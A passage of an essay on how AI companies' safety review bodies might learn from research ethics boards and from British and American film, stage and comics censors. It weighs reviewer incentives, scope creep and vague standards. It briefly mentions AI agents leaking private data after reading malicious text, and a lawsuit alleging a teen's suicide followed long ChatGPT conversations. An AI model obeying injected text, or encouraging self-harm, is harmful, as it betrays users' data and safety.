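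Slow reviews can harm a research university as well as outsiders, because they put at risk the grants that partly fund it. Babb found that the most cautious period ended in the mid-2000s, once institutions saw review as an unacceptable obstacle to medical research. IRB offices then reorganised to work faster, and some administrators later campaigned for a more flexible approach to social research. Faster review isn't necessarily less strict, but this history suggests that caution doesn't always keep growing.

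Reviewers can also become stricter even when nobody blames them for anything. Morris and colleagues describe an experiment by David Levari and others, who gave mock review boards invented proposals and gradually reduced the share that were unethical. Members kept flagging the same percentage, apparently by widening their idea of what was unethical. If AI models became safer, a review body might similarly keep finding fault at the old rate, and changing its incentives would not fix that.

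### How much risk justifies a stop

A small model separates the size of a risk from the reviewer's reasons for caring about it. Let *p* be the probability that a release does serious harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *D* the cost of stopping a release that would have been harmless. Approving the release has an expected cost of *pH*. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, because the stop is needless only if the release would have been harmless. Stopping is therefore right when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to:

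*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If serious harm is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, a reviewer should stop anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of causing serious harm and approve anything safer.

If a reviewer feels only a tenth of the loss from delay, as critics of IRBs describe, *D* is 0.5 and the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Another reviewer might feel three times the true loss from delay, because a late launch hurts their own career and savings, but only a fifth of the harm, because most of it happens to strangers. That reviewer weighs a loss of 15 against a harm of 20, and delays the launch only if the risk reaches about 43%.

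| Reviewer | Delay cost felt | Harm felt | Stops above | At 2% risk | At 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels the full costs | 5 | 100 | 4.8% | Approves | Stops |
| Feels a tenth of the delay | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% | Stops | Stops |
| Feels triple the delay and a fifth of the harm | 15 | 20 | 43% | Approves | Approves |

The same formula makes some reviewers too strict and others too lenient, even though nobody in the table is careless or dishonest. The weights are invented, but they show that the threshold depends only on how bad one kind of mistake feels to a reviewer relative to the other. A company that doubled the consequences its reviewers face for both kinds of mistake might get more careful work, but it wouldn't move the threshold.

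In this example, the lenient reviewer's mistake also does more damage than the strict reviewer's. At a 2% risk, the strict reviewer stops the release, with an expected loss of 4.9, when approval would have had an expected loss of 2. At a 20% risk, the lenient reviewer approves the release, with an expected loss of 20, when a stop would have had an expected loss of 4. The lenient mistake adds 16 to the expected loss, more than five times the 2.9 added by the strict one. Strict mistakes could still add up to more if most releases carry little risk.

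The model leaves out much of what reviewers do. They can often approve something with conditions, such as limiting a release to a few vetted customers, which reduces the possible harm without all the drawbacks of blocking it. IRBs work largely this way. One of Klitzman's interviewees said her board had the power to refuse a study but had never used it, and instead told researchers to do things differently.

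Reviewers can also use a delay to learn whether a model is dangerous. At a 3% risk, approval has an expected loss of 3 and a full stop has one of 4.85, so approval is the better of the two under the formula. But if a short delay adds a loss of only 1 and reliably reveals whether the danger is real, it is better than either. The data requests from OpenAI's safety committee could be valuable for this reason even when the model turns out to be safe.

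The most serious omission is that some harm cannot be undone. When a company can't recall a release, waiting keeps more options open. But the effects of delay are sometimes irreversible too. Morris and colleagues describe a planned study of students who had been struck by lightning on a hiking trip. The students would be on campus for only a short time, and the IRB never approved the study.

The formula is little help for the very worst harms. If *H* is a million rather than 100, the threshold drops to 0.0005%, and no reviewer can estimate a probability that finely. People then disagree about the estimate of *p*, which incentives can also distort. According to IFP, the US health department complained in 2011 that some IRBs tended to overestimate risks. A reviewer who wants a launch to go ahead may underestimate them just as sincerely, and outsiders will find it hard to tell a skewed estimate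 from a skewed threshold.

### Why AI reviewers may lean towards release

Reviewers at an AI company are under pressure to act like the lenient reviewer in the table. The company pays their salaries and often gives them shares, which a successful launch can make more valuable. The colleagues who built the model may be their friends and may have spent a year on it. If a competitor is about to release something similar, each week of delay looks more expensive and the marginal-risk argument for launching stronger.

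The critics' point about visibility is also reversed at AI companies, where a mistaken approval may be much harder to see than a delayed launch. Everyone in the company knows when a launch is delayed, and the finance team can estimate the lost sales. But if criminals use three companies' models and some ordinary software to attack a hospital, investigators may never establish which release made the attack possible.

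Financial interests may make IRBs too lenient. Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. James Wilson, who directed the institute behind the trial, had a large financial interest in a company that stood to benefit from it. The university depended on the same company for substantial research funding and had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy. IFP recounts that mostly internal faculty oversaw the work and that departures from the approved plan went uncorrected. One case can't prove that money caused the failure, but financial pressure could be greater at an AI company, which may depend on a handful of models, than at a university with thousands of other studies.

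Other factors push reviewers toward caution. Many people take safety jobs because they already worry about AI, and they may give the harm more weight than the formula assumes. Owning shares also gives reviewers some reason to be careful, since a disaster could ruin the company. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a release could do 100 units of damage and the company is worth 20, its owners have a financial reason to care about only a fifth of the harm, which is the figure in the table.

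Scandal or liability could reverse reviewers' tendency to favour release if people can trace the harm to a particular decision, and if the penalty is large and quick enough to compete with the rewards of launching. The Hopkins case met these conditions. The death could be traced to a single chemical, and within seven weeks the government had cut off money that the university badly needed. A lawsuit over an AI-assisted attack could take years, by which time the reviewers may have sold their shares and left. The Hugging Face break-in was much easier to trace, and OpenAI's pauses soon followed.

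Reviewers who become stricter after a scandal tend to focus on the kind of problem that caused the embarrassment, and the largest risks may lie elsewhere. A chatbot's offensive answer is easy to photograph and trace to the company responsible, but a small increase in the chance of a deadly pandemic leaves no such evidence. The same review body could therefore be too strict about what a model says while being too lenient about what it can help people do.

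### Changing the incentives

The right remedy depends on whether reviewers already tend to be too strict or too lenient. If a board barely feels the harm its delays cause, it makes sense to measure that harm. Morris and colleagues want institutional review boards to publish how long approvals take and how many revisions they require, and to seat a science advocate at every meeting to speak for the value of the research. Both ideas would make it easier for reviewers to see when they have wrongly held up research.

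An AI company's reviewers probably hear plenty about delay already, and another reminder could make them more lenient. A record of delays would be more useful if it left out lost revenue, because the public may lose nothing when sales go to a competitor. It should list what users had to do without, such as a better diagnostic tool that a hospital waited two months for. It should also list what the reviewers learned during each delay, whether they found a serious flaw or nothing.

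Some safety staff at AI companies have lost their jobs in disputed circumstances, and a reviewer who fears the same has a personal reason to avoid causing delays. A fixed term, with removal only by the board and only for misconduct or neglect, would reduce that fear. But it would also protect reviewers who block work out of habit, and it can't stop colleagues from treating reviewers coldly.

The most direct remedy for leniency is to separate reviewers' pay from launches. Companies could pay reviewers a higher salary instead of shares, with no bonus that depends on a release date or on sales. In the model, a reviewer who no longer feels triple the cost of delay, but still feels only a fifth of the harm, would have a threshold of 20% instead of 43%. That is still about four times the ideal threshold of 4.8%. To get closer, the reviewer would also have to feel more of the harm, through professional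 reputation, some form of liability or conscience.

Outside reviewers' pay still depends on launches if the company chooses them and can replace them. IFP proposes letting academic researchers choose among accredited IRBs, so that the boards have to compete on speed, clarity and rigour. That is a reasonable way to deal with university boards that have no reason to hurry. But if an AI company could choose its reviewers in the same way, a reviewer who wanted the next contract would have a reason to say yes. It would be better for a regulator or an industry fund to assign the reviewers and pay them for their time, whatever they decide.

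Reviewers' fears can also persist after a decision moves to another body. In INVESTED, a trial comparing flu vaccines, hospitals that handed ethics review to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for the others. But IFP notes that some of those hospitals still carried out parts of their own review.

It makes sense for an AI company to fix reviewers' pay first, then their job security, and only then start recording the losses that delays cause. Keeping that record is the cheapest of the three measures and the one product managers would like best, but on its own it would strengthen most reviewers' existing bias toward strictness or leniency.

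## How research ethics boards came to review more than they were created for

Better incentives won't help a review body that spends its time on cases that don't need review. Its scope consists of what it may review, the grounds on which it may object, and who decides whether a particular case falls within that scope.

People who complain of mission creep often conflate three kinds of growth. A board may start to review new kinds of research, as when one set up for drug trials takes on interviews. It may also find new grounds for objecting to the research it already reviews. The ethics committee that stopped a student from recruiting sex workers at Kingston University was reviewing a project well within its remit, but the restriction seemed to protect the university rather than the women. Paperwork can grow too, so that a study that once needed a four-page application now needs forty pages.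 These problems need different remedies. A shorter form would help a drug researcher, but an oral historian should not have to fill one in at all.

### From medical experiments to conversations

The historian Zachary Schrag (2011) recounts in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* that IRBs began as a response to abuses in medicine. In the 1960s the physician Henry Beecher documented dozens of unethical medical studies. In the early 1970s Americans learned about the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. In the *Belmont Report* (1978), a national commission then asked researchers to respect people's choices, avoid harming them, and share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

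Schrag's book *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) describes how ethics review was extended to social scientists. According to *Regulated Research*, a review of the book for the American Association of University Professors, the commission was supposed to cover behavioural as well as biomedical research but had no representatives from the social sciences. Its work led to a definition of research on human subjects that included "all surveys, all fieldwork, even conversations". The definition depended on the kind of activity, not on how dangerous it was, so an interview about village life came under the same system as an injection.

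Supporters of the wide definition had one notorious example, Laud Humphreys's *Tearoom Trade* (1970). Humphreys, a sociologist, watched men having sex in public toilets while posing as a participant, then used their licence plates to identify them. Schrag replies that covert research of this kind is rare.

Hundreds of social scientists protested between 1977 and 1980. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, campaigned to exempt whole categories of research that normally carry little risk, and in 1981 the government exempted some surveys and interviews with public officials. But boards later extended their review to projects with no federal money. Many universities had agreed with the government to apply the federal rules to all their research. A history student recording interviews without a grant could then need a board's permission, although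 Congress had never required it.

In 1966, eight years before the law passed, the sociologist Gresham Sykes reported fears that institutions would interpret the rules too strictly and that committees would struggle to judge specialised work. He also warned that a committee might become a "mere rubber stamp".

### The complaints and the Illinois White Paper

Many of the complaints Schrag has collected concern boards that applied medical rules to ordinary social contact. Irena Grugulis wanted to watch how people learned skills at a computer games company. Her committee demanded written consent from about 250 workers, every delivery person, and any waitress who served her while she chatted with an informant. The committee gave way only after a long correspondence. Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers about why they had turned to terrorism. His board, chaired by an expert on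 how window tinting affects drivers' vision, objected that prisoners can't consent freely and that the interviews might expose other terrorists to arrest.

Boards also came to object on more grounds. The sociologist Laura Stark observed three university boards and found that all of them judged proposals partly by their spelling and typing errors. Such errors are weak evidence that a study will hurt anyone, though they may suggest that the researcher is careless.

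Researchers whose reviews go smoothly seldom write about them, so we can't tell from these stories how often boards behave this way. Schrag also cites a survey of ethnographers, researchers who study people by spending time among them. Only 8% thought the changes their boards proposed would protect informants, and 32% thought the changes would harm informants. The survey is better evidence than the anecdotes, but it reflects only the opinions of researchers whose work the boards had reviewed.

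The 2005 Illinois White Paper is harder to dismiss as a grievance, because many of its authors had served on the University of Illinois's own IRB. Their chair, C. K. Gunsalus, had been the board's executive secretary. According to IRB Advisor's *Mission Creep* (2006), the group blamed the expansion of review on vague federal definitions of "research", "harm" and "risk", which left boards to set their own boundaries. Like the sociologist Sarah Babb, the group also pointed to boards' fear of penalties and federal auditors' focus on paperwork.

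One board told an anthropologist to get written consent from members of a tribe who couldn't read. Another wanted to review a study of Ronald Reagan's taped speeches in his presidential library because Reagan was still alive.

The White Paper's most useful argument is that overreach makes boards less effective at their original job. A board that spends hours on Reagan's speeches has less time for drug trials. Researchers who lose respect for the board also start to avoid it, so it hears less about the studies it most needs to see. Narrowing a review body's scope may therefore strengthen it, unlike many other safeguards against overreach, which weaken it.

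The paper proposed that boards stop reviewing some fields altogether, including oral history and journalism. It also recommended matching the level of review to the risk, using more flexible rules for research without federal money, and giving boards worked examples of harm outside medicine. Edward Bruner, an Illinois anthropologist, suggested that departments review their own fieldwork, or at least advise the board on it. Colleagues would understand the methods better, though they might find it awkward to refuse a friend.

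### The case for wide review

Social research can hurt people. Schrag himself describes how Sudhir Venkatesh, a sociologist studying residents' hidden earnings in a Chicago housing project, showed some of his notes to two powerful residents, who used them to extort money from their neighbours. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes published a book suggesting that adult brothers and sisters who lived together in an Irish village had incestuous anxieties. Villagers were still angry when she returned twenty years later.

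Schrag thinks that such cases are too rare to justify reviewing everybody. Stuart Plattner, who handled these issues at the US National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006, never learned of anyone harmed by taking part in anthropological research. But people harmed by a study are unlikely to report it to the agency that funds it. Jeffrey Cohen, a consultant to IRBs, told IRB Advisor that the harms of social research can be subtle and delayed, which makes them easy to miss. Harm may also have been rare because boards were preventing it. Schrag answers that nobody had shown a systematic problem before the boards were introduced either.

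Cohen argues more persuasively that researchers shouldn't be the ones to judge the risks of their own research, because they want to start work and so have a conflict of interest. A student who has already booked flights to a war zone may sincerely believe that the interviews there are harmless. Cohen adds that boards should consider respect and fairness as well as danger, since a researcher can exploit people without injuring them.

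Review can also help researchers who don't expect it to. Ellen Marakowitz, the Columbia University anthropologist and IRB member who wrote the AAUP review, had students who strongly opposed the process at first. Several later told her that it had made them think harder about the risks to the people they studied.

These arguments support having somebody other than the researcher look at a project, but they don't show that a full board has to do it. Cohen thinks a quick review, or a check that the project is exempt, can be enough. The remaining disagreement is whether a whole field can safely go without even that. Marjorie Speers, who led the main organisation accrediting IRBs, thought it couldn't, because a few projects in oral history or journalism might still count as research on human subjects.

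### The Michigan hospital checklist

The best-known dispute over IRB scope concerned a checklist of basic hygiene measures. Peter Pronovost, a critical care doctor at Johns Hopkins, worked with intensive care units across Michigan to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes doctors put into large veins. The units adopted the five-step checklist, which included reminders to wash hands and wear a sterile gown and gloves, and the researchers tracked infections.

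Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* that the median rate across 103 units fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean, which the worst units pull upwards, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The fall was large and lasted, though other improvements in the hospitals may have contributed, because the researchers compared rates before and after the change.

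A reader of the article complained to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the agency that had suspended research at Johns Hopkins in 2001. The reader objected that the researchers had not sought IRB review, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. Johns Hopkins had treated the project as exempt.

On November 6, 2007, OHRP (2007) informed the Michigan Health & Hospital Association, which had received the main grant, that the project was not exempt. The agency counted both patients and hospital staff as research subjects, and found that the association had not obtained proper IRB approval or met the rules on consent. According to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the agency's position was that the project needed approval at each hospital and consent from both staff and patients. The association had already told the 67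 hospitals involved to suspend all project activities until they had approval.

In *A Lifesaving Checklist*, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande (2007) wrote in the *New York Times* that OHRP had shut down a program that saved more than 1,500 lives in 18 months, a decision he called "bizarre and dangerous". Two weeks later OHRP (2008) replied that it had never prohibited the checklist, and that any hospital could use one without IRB approval if its only aim was better care. The reply stated the rules correctly, but OHRP had also acknowledged the suspension of "all activities" in the project as a corrective action. The collection of follow-up data certainly stopped, and a cautious hospital manager could easily have taken "all activities" to include the checklist.

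The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) closed the case on February 14, 2008. It now accepted that the Michigan hospitals were using the checklist as standard practice and sending Johns Hopkins only data without patients' identities. The hospitals were therefore no longer doing research on human subjects and needed no approval to continue. The agency added that the original study would probably have qualified for a faster form of review and a waiver of consent. According to its parallel letter to Johns Hopkins (OHRP, 2008), an IRB had approved the researchers' new application on January 4, but they turned out not to need that approval.

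Many people regarded this as a reversal. *Michigan patient safety study gets HHS approval to resume* (O'Reilly, 2008) reported that Ezekiel Emanuel, then head of bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health, thought the agency had essentially admitted a mistake. Ivor Pritchard, the agency's acting director, told The Hospitalist that the project had changed, not the agency's reading of the rules. Pritchard was right in a narrow sense, since the agency never withdrew its finding about the original study. But the agency took more than three months after its first letter to confirm that hospitals could go on counting infections.

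The faster review wouldn't have been very fast either. O'Reilly said these reviews took about six weeks on average and sometimes up to a year, and dozens of hospitals might each have needed one.

The problem began with how the rules defined research. A hospital could require its doctors to wash their hands without anyone's approval, but it might need a board's approval to join a study of whether handwashing worked. The risk to patients was the same or lower in the study, because someone was tracking infections. Pronovost wanted the agency to stop arguing about whether such work was research and use a "risk-based framework" instead.

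In Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*, he also complained about how much work one letter from a concerned citizen had caused. A regulator has to act on a single complaint if it describes a real danger, but here the agency could have asked early whether anyone was at risk, and let the data collection continue while it sorted out the paperwork.

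### What the revised rules changed

The Common Rule is the set of regulations on human research that most US federal departments share. In 2011 the government proposed revising it, partly because over-regulating social research could distract boards from the few social studies that did put people at risk. The final version came out in January 2017 and took effect two years later.

The government had considered excluding several categories of work from the rule. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* explains that the government dropped this plan because critics expected more confusion and asked who would decide whether an exclusion applied and how anyone would document the decision. It instead changed some definitions and expanded the list of exemptions. Somebody usually checks that a project qualifies for an exemption before it begins, a step researchers could have skipped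 under an exclusion.

The revised rule gave oral historians much of what they wanted. It places oral history, journalism and biography outside its definition of research when they focus on the particular people they describe. Some exempt studies that collect sensitive information still need a limited review, in which the board checks how the researchers will protect privacy. According to the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, boards no longer have to re-examine approved studies each year if the studies went through the faster form of review or have only data analysis left.

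The volume of review then seems to have fallen. Tsan and Van Hook (2022) found that between 2016 and 2021 the number of exempt research plans rose by 159%, while the number needing continuing review fell by 28%. Only 48% of plans were under the revised rule by 2021, so the effect may have grown since. But the comparison starts three years before the rule took effect, and some of the change could have other causes. The figures also don't measure whether boards now object on fewer grounds, or whether any dangerous study was wrongly exempted.

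Boards don't necessarily review less when the rules allow it. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* argues that exemption already suited the vast majority of social and behavioural studies but boards underused it. A board that fears blame has little to gain from declaring a study exempt, however long the list of exemptions is.

The revision also required most federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single board, from January 2020. The flu vaccine trial INVESTED had suggested that a central board could save weeks. Results since then look less encouraging. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* cites research finding that the policy has often "shifted or even increased burden", although its author was arguing against a defender of the reform and had reason to choose unfavourable studies. Even where a single board reduces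 duplication, studies that didn't need review still have to go through it.

### What exemptions buy, and what they risk

Suppose a board has 2,000 reviewer hours a year and receives 1,000 submissions. If it treats them all alike, each gets two hours. If it exempts 900 that carry little risk, the other 100 get 20 hours each. Sorting the submissions at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, leaving 17.5 hours for each of the 100 remaining submissions.

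Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 submissions are dangerous, that a two-hour review catches half of these, and that a 20-hour review catches nine in ten. (These rates are invented, and sorting time is left out for simplicity.) Reviewing everything briefly misses five dangerous cases on average. Exempting 900 and reviewing the other 100 for 20 hours each misses only one on average if the sorting is perfect. If the board wrongly exempts one dangerous case, it misses about 1.9 in total. If it wrongly exempts four, it misses about 4.6, which is still slightly fewer than five.

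| What the board does | Dangerous cases it misses, on average |
|---|---|
| Reviews all 1,000 for two hours | 5 |
| Exempts 900, with no mistakes | 1 |
| Exempts 900, including one dangerous case | 1.9 |
| Exempts 900, including four dangerous cases | 4.6 |
| Exempts 900, including five dangerous cases | 5.5 |

This assumes that all ten cases are equally harmful. If one would do 20 times as much harm as each of the others and the board mistakenly exempts it, the expected harm is 20.9 units, compared with 14.5 if the board had reviewed everything briefly. The sorting rule therefore matters most for the worst cases. A submission should get a full review if it could plausibly do extreme harm, even if it is probably safe.

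Random checks on exempt cases are worth doing but are unlikely to catch a rare disaster. If one of the 900 exempt submissions were dangerous and the board spent 100 hours checking 50 of them, it would have a 1 in 18 chance of picking that one. The checks are more useful for finding out whether people fill in the forms honestly. Pronovost said that on one application his team had "checked a different box" and quickly got approval. If one box makes that much difference, someone other than the applicant should sometimes review that answer.

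### Triggers and tiers for AI review

An AI company could set the scope of its review body by writing down in advance what triggers a review. Good triggers would describe a change in danger, such as a model reaching a new level of skill at cyberattacks, getting access to the company's training code, or being released for download. "Any important launch" is a poor trigger because executives and reviewers will disagree about which launches are important, especially when a launch is urgent.

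The Michigan case suggests that if only models tested for dangerous abilities needed a full review, staff would have a reason to skip the tests. The company should therefore run a basic set of tests on every new model, and the results should determine how much review it gets.

A tiered system might work like this:

| Tier | Example | Who looks at it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A cheaper version of a model already on sale, with no new abilities in the basic tests | Staff file a short record, and reviewers check a sample | Move it to a higher tier |
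| Short review | An existing model that gains the ability to send email for users | One or two reviewers | Ask for changes or refer it to the full body |
| Full review | A model that might help someone make a biological weapon, or one that will do AI research inside the company with little supervision | The whole body, with outside test results | Delay or block it |

The grounds for objection also need limits. A review body given the power to stop models that could help cause mass deaths shouldn't be able to stop one because its jokes might embarrass the company. Reviewers who notice the jokes can still tell the product team.

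Disputes about scope will still arise, and neither side should settle them alone. The developer wants the model outside the body's remit for the same reason that a researcher wants an exemption. The reviewers may want it inside because they fear blame or because they believe their subject matters most. The company could agree in advance on an outside person with technical knowledge who decides whether a case falls within the written triggers, but not whether the model is safe. That person would have to work quickly, because a company could release several models in the time such a decision can take. In April 2008 Pronovost asked the federal agency how its rules would apply if Johns Hopkins took the checklist to other states, and OHRP (2008) answered on July 30, nearly four months later.

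New powers should also come with an expiry date. If a scandal leads a company to give its reviewers authority over, say, chatbots' medical advice, that authority could lapse after a year unless the board examines the reviewers' findings and votes to renew it. Under such a rule, universities that extended IRB review to unfunded projects would have had to defend the decision regularly. Core powers, such as authority over weapons risks, should not expire this way, because a company in a close race with a competitor could let them lapse by failing to hold a vote. Ending those powers should require a public decision.

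### From weapons to mental health

Kolter's description of what OpenAI's safety committee covers is a good test of these ideas. He told O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Besides weapons and mental health, he mentioned the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and AI agents that leak private data after reading malicious text.

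This may not be mission creep, since OpenAI gave the committee a broad remit over safety and security from the start. The concern about mental health was also a response to evidence. In 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son, who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A committee that ignored such a case because it involved no weapons would be hard to defend.

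"The entire swath" has no obvious limit. Somebody could describe political bias, bad financial advice or children cheating at school as safety issues. Nearly every new chatbot raises some question about its users' mental health, while few models raise a new question about bioweapons, so the committee could spend so much time on mental health that it has too little left for bioweapons. Its publicly known members are also stronger in computing, security, business and law than in psychiatry.

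Stopping a launch may not be the best remedy for this kind of harm either. Psychological dependence on a chatbot can develop over months, so tests before release may miss it. If OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, it can change the model's behaviour when monitoring reveals a problem. Reviewers should still be able to block a launch if tests show that a model encourages suicide. For most other effects on mental health, a separate group of clinicians with access to usage data would probably do more good than giving the committee another topic to review.

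Widening a review body's scope is reasonable when there is good evidence of a serious new risk, when review beforehand could catch it, and when nobody better placed is already dealing with it. Somebody other than the reviewers should also agree. OpenAI's greater attention to models in training after the Hugging Face break-in fits these conditions well, because the danger had already materialised and only the company could see inside its own training runs. The extension of IRB review to ordinary interviews fits them poorly, because it rested on weak evidence of harm and the boards often knew less about the risks than the researchers did.

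Anthropic has set a narrower scope by limiting its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophic risk. It handles more common harms through other rules, such as those on how customers may use its models. This lets the people who assess the worst dangers focus on them, and makes it easier to settle disputes about whether something belongs in a Risk Report. But a product could damage thousands of users' mental health without triggering the company's most formal review. Other staff may well catch the problem, but the policy wouldn't require anyone to report it to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

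Anthropic's narrow scope is better for a body that can stop a release, provided the company gives the lesser harms to a second group with its own staff and the right to take serious cases to the board. Without that group, the narrow scope would leave users with less protection than OpenAI's broad one, at least on paper.

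## What film, stage and book censors did with vague standards

Limiting what a body may review does little good if its members can stretch the meaning of the words they apply. A committee that may block only "unsafe" research papers can block far more if it counts embarrassing papers as unsafe, and not just those useful to a bomb-maker.

A standard is the test that a reviewer applies to a case. Some standards are rules that another person could check, such as "no paper may print the full genetic sequence of a virus on this list". Others are words such as "immoral", "indecent" or "unsafe", which leave the decision to the reviewer. Rules have faults too. A ban on nudity would block a documentary about breast cancer but would allow a film that glorifies rape if it contains no nudity. Reviewers therefore need some discretion, but other people should be able to tell whether they are using it well.

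A company can find out how vague a standard is by giving the same papers to two reviewers who can't confer and checking how often they agree. Some of that agreement will be due to chance. If each reviewer blocks 10% of papers at random, they will both approve 81% and both block 1%, so they will agree on 82% without sharing any standard. If they actually agree on 90%, that is only 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, and the decision on a paper still depends a great deal on who reviews it. High agreement doesn't prove that the standard is a good one, since two censors can share a prejudice.

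### The Lord Chamberlain

Parliament gave the Lord Chamberlain power over new plays in 1737, after Henry Fielding and other playwrights had mocked the prime minister, Robert Walpole, on the London stage. An act of 1843 allowed him to forbid plays only when he thought it necessary to preserve good manners, decorum or the public peace. He alone decided what those words meant, so the act hardly limited him.

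In 1909 a parliamentary committee recommended letting theatres stage plays without a licence, at the risk of prosecution afterwards. It also listed the grounds on which the Lord Chamberlain should refuse a licence, including indecency, offensive portrayals of living people and damage to relations with a friendly country. Parliament never passed the reform, so the Lord Chamberlain kept his veto. His office still adopted the list as a guide, which gave it more reasons to refuse plays.

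The Lord Chamberlain's office licensed Samuel Beckett's *Endgame* in French in 1957. When the Royal Court Theatre submitted the English translation, the office objected to a scene in which the characters try to pray and one of them says of God, "The bastard! He doesn't exist!" After months of argument, Beckett changed "bastard" to "swine" and the office accepted the line. Nobody could have worked out from "good manners" or "decorum" that the original line was acceptable in French, or that "bastard" was worse than "swine".

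The office usually bargained like this in private, by letter and over lunch, with the theatre's manager rather than the writer. A manager who had already hired actors had good reason to accept a few cuts. Audiences saw the agreed version and had no way of knowing what was missing. Historians know about these negotiations mainly because the office kept its readers' reports and letters, which are now in the British Library with the scripts.

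The vague wording also made it easy for censors to protect important people. In 1907 the Lord Chamberlain stopped performances of Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Mikado*, a comic opera more than twenty years old, for fear of offending a visiting Japanese prince. In 1938 his office refused *Follow My Leader*, a farce about Hitler by Terence Rattigan and Anthony Goldschmidt. It licensed the play only after Britain had gone to war with Germany, when a play about a dictator was less useful. There was a diplomatic argument for both decisions, but the government could make the same argument against almost any joke at a foreign ruler's expense.

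Until 1958 the Lord Chamberlain's office refused nearly every play that dealt openly with homosexuality. Theatres got round this by turning themselves into private clubs, whose members could watch unlicensed plays. The Royal Court did the same in 1965 for Edward Bond's *Saved*, after the office demanded the removal of a scene in which young men stone a baby to death. The authorities prosecuted the theatre and won, but the case made the system look absurd. Parliament abolished theatre censorship in 1968, and the musical *Hair*, in which cast members appeared naked, opened in London the day after the new law took effect.

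### From forbidden subjects to public consultation

The British film industry set up and paid for the British Board of Film Censors in 1912, because local councils had begun using fire-safety licences to control what cinemas showed. The board started with two firm rules, against nudity and any portrayal of Christ. By 1916 its president, T. P. O'Connor, could list 43 grounds for cutting or rejecting a film. They included "indecorous dancing", the relations of capital and labour, and stories that showed British officers in India in a bad light.

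This list was more specific than "decorum", and a producer could learn something from it, though some items were as vague as anything the Lord Chamberlain used. A specific rule can still serve the wrong purpose. A ban on films about capital and labour is fairly easy to apply, and this one kept strikes off the screen for the benefit of employers and governments.

The stage and film censors reached different decisions on *Love on the Dole*, Walter Greenwood's novel about unemployment in Salford, and no written rule accounted for the difference. The Lord Chamberlain licensed a stage version, which ran successfully in London in 1935. The next year the film board's script readers advised producers against filming it, partly because they thought it dwelt on the sordid side of poverty. Officials were probably more nervous about cinema because its audience was larger and poorer. A film finally appeared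 in 1941, when unemployment was low and the story was less likely to provoke anger.

The British Board of Film Censors discouraged a film of *Love on the Dole* at the script stage, so there was no finished film to ban. Producers sent scripts to the board early to avoid wasting money, and a discouraging letter was usually enough to stop a project. In 1937 the board's president, Lord Tyrrell, boasted that no film then showing in London dealt with any of the burning questions of the day. A count of rejected films from that period would make the board look much milder than it was.

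The board gradually came to rely more on age ratings, so that it could keep a film from children without keeping it from everybody. In the 1980s it replaced "Censors" in its name with "Classification". Since about 2000 it has published detailed guidelines and revised them every few years after consulting the public. About 12,000 people took part in the consultation for the 2024 version, which is more relaxed about cannabis and stricter about some sex scenes in films open to younger teenagers.

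The guidelines still contain words such as "moderate" and "strong", but a distributor can predict a new film's rating fairly well by comparing it with earlier films. The surveys also give the board a reason to loosen or tighten its standards. The Lord Chamberlain usually found out that opinion had changed when a theatre defied him. But a survey can't settle whether a film does harm, and a majority may want to suppress something that a minority badly needs to see.

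### Hollywood and the comics publishers

American film studios adopted the Production Code in 1930, when several states already had censorship boards and politicians were threatening federal control. The studios often ignored it until 1934, when Catholic campaigners organised a boycott. The studios then created the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, a Catholic former journalist, and agreed not to release films without its seal. Because the largest studios also owned many of the best cinemas, a film without a seal could be shown in few places.

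The code mixed broad principles with narrow rules. No film was to "lower the moral standards" of its audience, which could mean anything. The code also banned showing sexual relationships between Black and white people, a clear but prejudiced rule. Breen's staff read scripts, sent objections to the studios and then checked the finished films.

In 1936 Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer was preparing to film *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about a fascist dictatorship in the United States. Breen sent the studio a long list of changes and warned that the film could cause trouble abroad. The studio dropped the project. Lewis blamed the censors, who denied banning anything, and the studio cited costs. All of them may have been partly right. The studio sold films in Germany and Italy, so it already had reasons to be nervous, and Breen's letter gave it another. When a censor gives advice rather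 than orders, it can be impossible to tell afterwards who made the decision.

Breen's office lost its power over studios when they could make money without its approval. It refused a seal to Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* (1953) for treating seduction too lightly, but United Artists released the film anyway and it did well. By then an antitrust case was forcing the big studios to sell their cinemas, and the Supreme Court had extended free-speech protection to films. The industry relaxed the code several times before replacing it with age ratings in 1968.

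Comics publishers copied the film industry in 1954 by forming the Comics Code Authority, which checked each comic before printing. The code was voluntary, but many wholesalers would not carry a comic without the Authority's seal. Publishers feared that Congress or the states would act, because the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham had told the public and a Senate committee that comics caused juvenile delinquency. Many years later, the researcher Carol Tilley went through Wertham's papers and found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

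Under the code, comics could not show police officers, judges or officials in a way that encouraged disrespect for authority. Good always had to defeat evil. The code also forbade attacks on racial groups, so the Authority's best-known decision is especially strange.

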